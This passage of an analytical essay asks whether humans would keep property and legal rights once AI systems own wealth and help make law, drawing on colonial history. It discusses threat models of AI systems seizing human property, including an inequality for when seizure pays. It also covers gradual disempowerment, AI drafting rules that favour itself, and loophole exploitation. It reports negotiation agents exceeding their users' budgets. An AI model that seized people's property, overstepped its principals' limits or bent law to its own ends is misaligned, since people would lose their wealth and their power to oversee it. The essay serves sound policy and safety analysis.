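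Assadi's better answer to such cases is that these peoples did not initially share a property system with their conquerors. He argues that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, although the man could never understand its corporate structure, because both hold property under the same law. If AI systems enter the economy gradually and acquire property under existing law, they would come to depend on that law as Amazon does.

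The colonial record partly supports this distinction. American judges protected Juan Percheman's Spanish land grant, for example. But sharing a legal system has not always protected owners. German Jews had held property under the same law as their neighbours since the nineteenth century, yet in 1938 the Nazi government made them register their assets and began forcing them to sell their remaining businesses, many of which other Germans bought cheaply. Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology, which he does not expect to be the usual problem with AI. Ideology may explain why the government acted, but the buyers were also pursuing their own interests, and fear that they would be targeted next did not stop them.

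### When taking would pay

None of these writers calculates how costly the loss of trust would have to be to protect humans. A simple inequality, which is not theirs, gives a rough idea. Suppose humans hold a share *h* of all wealth and AI owners hold the rest, 1 − *h*. If the AI owners take everything humans have, they gain *h*. They also lose a fraction *d* of their own wealth through fighting, lost trade and lower investment, which comes to *d*(1 − *h*). Taking pays when

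*h* > *d*(1 − *h*).

| Human share of wealth | Taking pays if AI owners lose less than |
|---|---|
| 50% | everything they own |
| 10% | about 11% of their wealth |
| 1% | about 1% |
| 0.1% | about 0.1% |

A smaller human share is thus easier to protect, because there is less to gain by taking it. This favours Assadi, who expects AI systems to end up owning most property whatever humans do. But *d* could also be very small. If AI owners are confident that only human property will be taken, they will keep investing, as settlers did on land taken from indigenous peoples.

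The inequality also treats AI owners as a single party. Suppose one AI system owns 1 percent of all wealth and can seize the 1 percent that humans own. Doing so doubles its wealth, so it still gains if the resulting panic costs every owner nearly half of what they have. Georgia's settlers similarly got the Cherokee farms while the federal government paid for the soldiers.

Filan worried that even if each AI system had only a 0.5 percent chance of taking human property, one might do it and leave the others with less reason to hold back. With 100 systems acting independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 39 percent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning". He suggested that AI systems might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land. The United States had tried to police settlers elsewhere in the 1780s, with little success. Filan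 added that it would have been hard for the country to police Jackson, because he was its president.

When Filan asked for numbers, Assadi hesitantly guessed that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement was roughly 5 to 10 percent if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. He thinks much of the risk that remains with property rights comes from a single AI system or a well-coordinated group that quickly outgrows the rest of the world economy. It would not need other owners' work or investment, so it would lose little by frightening them. Salib and Goldstein likewise think that legal rights would not restrain a system that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing.

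Assadi's estimates do not cover smaller losses. He expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them. He thinks that if humans deny AI systems all rights and end up fighting them, humans may fare like the Cherokee, who were left with something, but less than they were owed.

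## Whether human rights would survive law made and enforced by AI systems

The ice-cream seller in Assadi's example is safe from Amazon because the same law protects both, but a government can change that law. The Māori who lived on the Heretaunga block lost it through a court title and a signed sale. Several writers on AI think humans could lose their property to AI systems in similar ways, even if those systems respected every title deed.

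### Taxes on idle owners

Some people in online debates about AI worry about a heavy land tax. A flat that houses one person could hold several hundred server racks, so a tax based on the land's most profitable use might far exceed the owner's income. A government could even tax matter, including the carbon in people's bodies.

Suppose a woman with an income of $50,000 owns a house on a site that an AI company would rent for $200,000 a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the site is worth $4 million. A new tax takes 80 percent of the rental value, or $160,000 a year. She cannot afford this, so she sells. The buyer will have to pay the tax too, which leaves $40,000 a year from the site, so it sells for $800,000. If the tax took the whole rental value, she would get almost nothing.

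Supporters of land taxes answer that the landowner did nothing to make her site valuable. Francis Fenton said the same of Māori landowners in 1876. The argument is fair if she gets a share of the revenue, but if an AI-run government spends it on more computers, she has lost most of her land's value without compensation.

This tax resembles Vattel's duty to cultivate, since both disadvantage owners who use land less productively than somebody else would. Many Native Americans also lost their Dawes Act plots over unpaid taxes. But Vattel's rule did not apply to European nations that left land idle, whereas a land tax could apply to AI owners too. People who own shares in a fast-growing economy might earn enough to pay the tax, so the danger is greatest for those who own a home and little else.

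### Guardians for incompetent owners

Humans could also keep title to their wealth but lose control of it. In art with code's *Guardianship* (2026), a blog post that an AI model helped to write, the law requires owners to pass a competency test before they make financial decisions. One part of the test is to make a profit while placing a hundred trades in a second. Every human fails and becomes a "protected ward" with an AI guardian.

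The post includes computer-checked proofs that this is inevitable, but they are circular. They set human capacity at 10, assume that the economy's complexity rises above 10, and conclude that complexity exceeds capacity. The post's own counterargument is better, which is that if the guardians keep making the economy more complex, their wards can never qualify to dismiss them, however badly the guardians behave.

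The US government used this kind of power when it sold Kiowa and Comanche land without the owners' consent. Under the Dawes Act, though, many owners lost their plots only after the trust ended, so being unable to sell can protect an owner if the guardian is honest. Guardianship for all humans would be harder to introduce, since courts must now judge each person's incompetence separately. Many people already let professionals manage their savings, but they can move the money if they are unhappy.

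### Contracts with a better-informed party

African rulers who signed the Royal Niger Company's forms often depended on interpreters to know what they were signing. A person who signs a contract drafted by an AI system might understand it no better. But she could have her own AI system read it and bargain for her. How well that protected her would depend largely on how much a stronger AI agent can get out of a weaker one.

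Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate the prices of cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made about 13 times as much profit as GPT-3.5, the weakest model. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the choice of seller changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, compared with only 2.6 points for the choice of buyer when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Some agents also exceeded their users' budgets, and buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, although they had been told to pay as little as possible.

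These models are now old, and newer ones make fewer bad deals. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for their own side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the middle and top groups did so in at most 0.6 percent. The split of the gains depended mostly on how patient each agent was instructed to be. Any user can set this for free, though the best setting varied by role and model.

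Other results are mixed. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that exploitative bargaining patterns persist in frontier models. But in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), most models ignored their bargaining position. Sellers with poor alternatives still opened with very high prices, and models often gave up more when they were in the stronger position. Ignoring bargaining position would help weak parties while it lasted, but developers have an obvious commercial reason to train it out of their models.

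None of these experiments tested a person's agent against a far more capable system. They suggest that a reasonably good agent protects its user from a ruinous contract but not from a poor price. Competition raised prices for Māori sellers in Hawke's Bay, and human owners might likewise gain more from several rival AI buyers than from a slightly better agent.

### Owning capital without keeping up

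In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks humans could lose most of their economic power even if nobody taxes, supervises or cheats them. Millidge compares humans to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within a century or two the aristocrats had become a minor power, even in countries where the change was peaceful.

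Millidge gives several reasons. The fastest growth came from new kinds of capital, factories and railways, and landowners did not know which would succeed. They could not invest in everything, because many successful firms started small and grew on their own profits. Landowners could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus because they knew what a field would yield, but they could not tell what a factory would earn. AI systems could save in the same way, by keeping part of what they produce with capital that humans own. And shareholders rarely control the managers who run their companies, so humans might own AI-run firms without being able to direct them.

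The loss compounds. Suppose humans own everything at the start and keep a fixed fraction of their share in each round of growth, while the economy doubles in size each round:

| Fraction kept each round | Human share after 10 rounds | Human wealth after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 90% | about 926 times the original |
| 90% | about 35% | about 357 times the original |
| 50% | about 0.1% | the same as at the start |

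Millidge thinks that incumbents today probably keep less than half. In this example, human wealth grows only if the fraction kept, multiplied by the factor by which the economy grows, is more than one. Millidge accepts that people could become much richer while their share shrinks towards zero. But they would be in trouble if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy faster than human wealth grew.

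In the discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, readers disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and another cited the French royal family, Native American chiefs and the Qing dynasty as counterexamples. A stronger objection is that if people can build AI systems that are loyal to them and as capable as any others, they will have managers who know as much as their rivals do, which the aristocrats lacked. Millidge's argument therefore depends on how well people can align AI systems with their owners' wishes.

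### States that no longer need their citizens

Millidge expects human political power to last longer than human economic power, and welfare payments to spread some of the wealth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Governments today need their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, and AI systems do the work of soldiers, police and clerks, a government loses little by ignoring its people. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

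This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. A country that keeps humans in these jobs may fall behind its rivals, so each government has a reason to automate. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. The law could become too complex for people to deal with without AI systems. Taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income would help people in the short run, but would also make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

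Colonial history partly supports this argument. Settlers in Tasmania wanted the land and had little use for the people on it. But being needed did not always protect people, since Leopold's regime in the Congo needed Africans' labour and took it by force. People gain from a government's dependence on them only if they can safely withhold what it needs, as taxpayers and soldiers in a democracy sometimes can. The comparison with oil states is also less bleak than it sounds, because some of them pay their citizens generously while giving them little political power.

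### The case that protections would hold

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, where Assadi works, argues that humans can lose power peacefully without losing their rights. Any one person is already helpless against the rest of society, yet most people do not live in fear of it, because the law protects them. Like Hanson, Barnett thinks humans could live among AI systems as retirees do, and that many would prosper, as some aristocrats did when their class declined. He also thinks sophisticated AI systems may deserve a share in deciding the future, as children do when they grow up.

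Barnett's definition of a peaceful transition excludes cases where AI systems take all human wealth or subvert the law so that humans lose their rights. He makes a good case that people could live well if the law held, but he does not show that it would hold. His example of the lone individual is also weaker than it looks, because laws against robbery protect nearly everyone who could vote to repeal them, whereas AI lawmakers might not need the laws that protect retired humans. The aristocrats had the advantage of sitting in parliament while their power declined.

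Existing institutions might also adapt before humans lose control of them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. He argues that people would notice what was happening to them, organize, and demand new laws, and that people decide whether to use the technologies available to them. There is already some evidence of resistance. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community.

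Jedlička is right that slow decline without opposition is unlikely, but he doesn't show that the opposition would win, and he expects that the conflict itself could be very disruptive. The Māori King movement nearly stopped land sales, but only for a few years. People today are in a much stronger position than Māori were then, because humans still control every parliament and army.

### Who writes and applies the law now

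Human officials still approve the laws, but AI systems increasingly help write them. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists examples. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT wrote. The United Arab Emirates plans to draft national laws with AI, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to do the same with regulations. Some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions, and in 2025 some admitted it only after others found invented material in their rulings.

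Kolt worries about AI systems making and enforcing more of the law. A few companies make the best models, so the same model might help draft a law and later help a judge interpret it, repeating its own mistakes. An AI system could also write rules that favour itself, for example by loosening the regulation of cryptocurrencies it uses. AI lawmakers could change rules faster than people could learn them, or require precautions that only a machine could take. AI police could punish every small offence, including peaceful disobedience of an unjust law. Kolt points out that AI systems already help write rules for themselves. Several Claude models contributed to the constitution that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour, and drafted parts of it.

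AI systems cannot own property or sue in their own names. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 banned granting them legal personhood. Like much colonial law, these statutes tie rights to a status, here being human. But they are easy to get around, because a company can own property and let an AI system make its decisions. Kolt mentions websites where AI agents can already hire people to act for them. A legislature can also repeal such a statute by an ordinary vote.

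### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI companies argued publicly over how much authority people should give up. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cites past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Castro reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

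Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that letting AI govern society is different from letting it drive a car or design a drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its original report. Anthropic and its rivals all sell systems that do more and more human work, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do.

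Amodei's distinction is clear for driving but much less so for law. Drafting a regulation and summarizing a case for a judge are each tasks. If AI systems do nearly all such tasks and officials usually accept the results, the systems have a large part in governing, even though nobody decided they should. The rulers of Obako, who had promised to follow British advice, could not dismiss their advisers. A parliament today can stop using an AI system, as long as it still employs people who could do the work.

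### AI systems that obey the law

One proposed safeguard is to build AI agents that refuse to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that lawless agents could threaten life, liberty and the rule of law. Under its proposal, an agent should refuse an illegal order even if obeying would benefit the person who gave it (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify this before they give agents any public power. O'Keefe and colleagues call the idea "only a first step", and more than forty scholars met in August 2025 to develop it (Institute for Law & AI, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026).

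Because agents like these obey the law, they protect people only while the law does. They would have helped some victims of colonial government. They would not have sent Kanaks into exile under a penalty that no law allowed, or kept Samuel Worcester in prison after the Supreme Court voided his conviction. But they would have carried out the Native Lands Acts, enforced Bourke's proclamation and jailed Algerians for travelling without a permit.

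An AI system can also obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system every law and all the world's financial data, and telling it to make the most profit it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes that humans would never notice. Humans exploit loopholes too, as the lawyer's clerk who forced the auction near Mostaganem did. Kolt would prefer AI systems that accept the law as a standard for their own conduct and respect its purpose, but he doubts that anyone yet knows how to build such systems or reliably test for these qualities.

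Permanently building today's law into AI systems would not be enough to protect people, because the law will have to change. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that actions that are harmless when one person does them may do damage when billions of AI agents do them, so legislators may have to amend rules written for humans. In the discussion of *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, its author limits the idea to "human-originating rules", so an agent could ignore a law that AI systems had made alone. But a law that an AI system drafts and a parliament passes without reading would still count as human-originating.

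### Keeping humans in charge of lawmaking

The other main safeguard is for humans to keep making the law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and requiring their work to be simple enough for people to understand. They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for each person's interests. They expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up the benefits of automation may fall behind others that do not.

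A later legislature could also repeal these rules. An official who must approve a thousand AI decisions a day will probably stop reading them, so the rule requiring human approval could fail even if no one repeals it. The requirement that people understand the law seems the most useful of the three, because voters who can read a bill for themselves have a chance to object before it passes.

A country could make some rights harder to repeal. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abandon its protection of human dignity. Such a rule would stop an ordinary majority from putting all humans under guardianship, if the courts enforced it. But judges can change how much a right protects people without changing the text. The US Supreme Court did this to Native title when it returned to *Johnson* without overruling *Worcester*.
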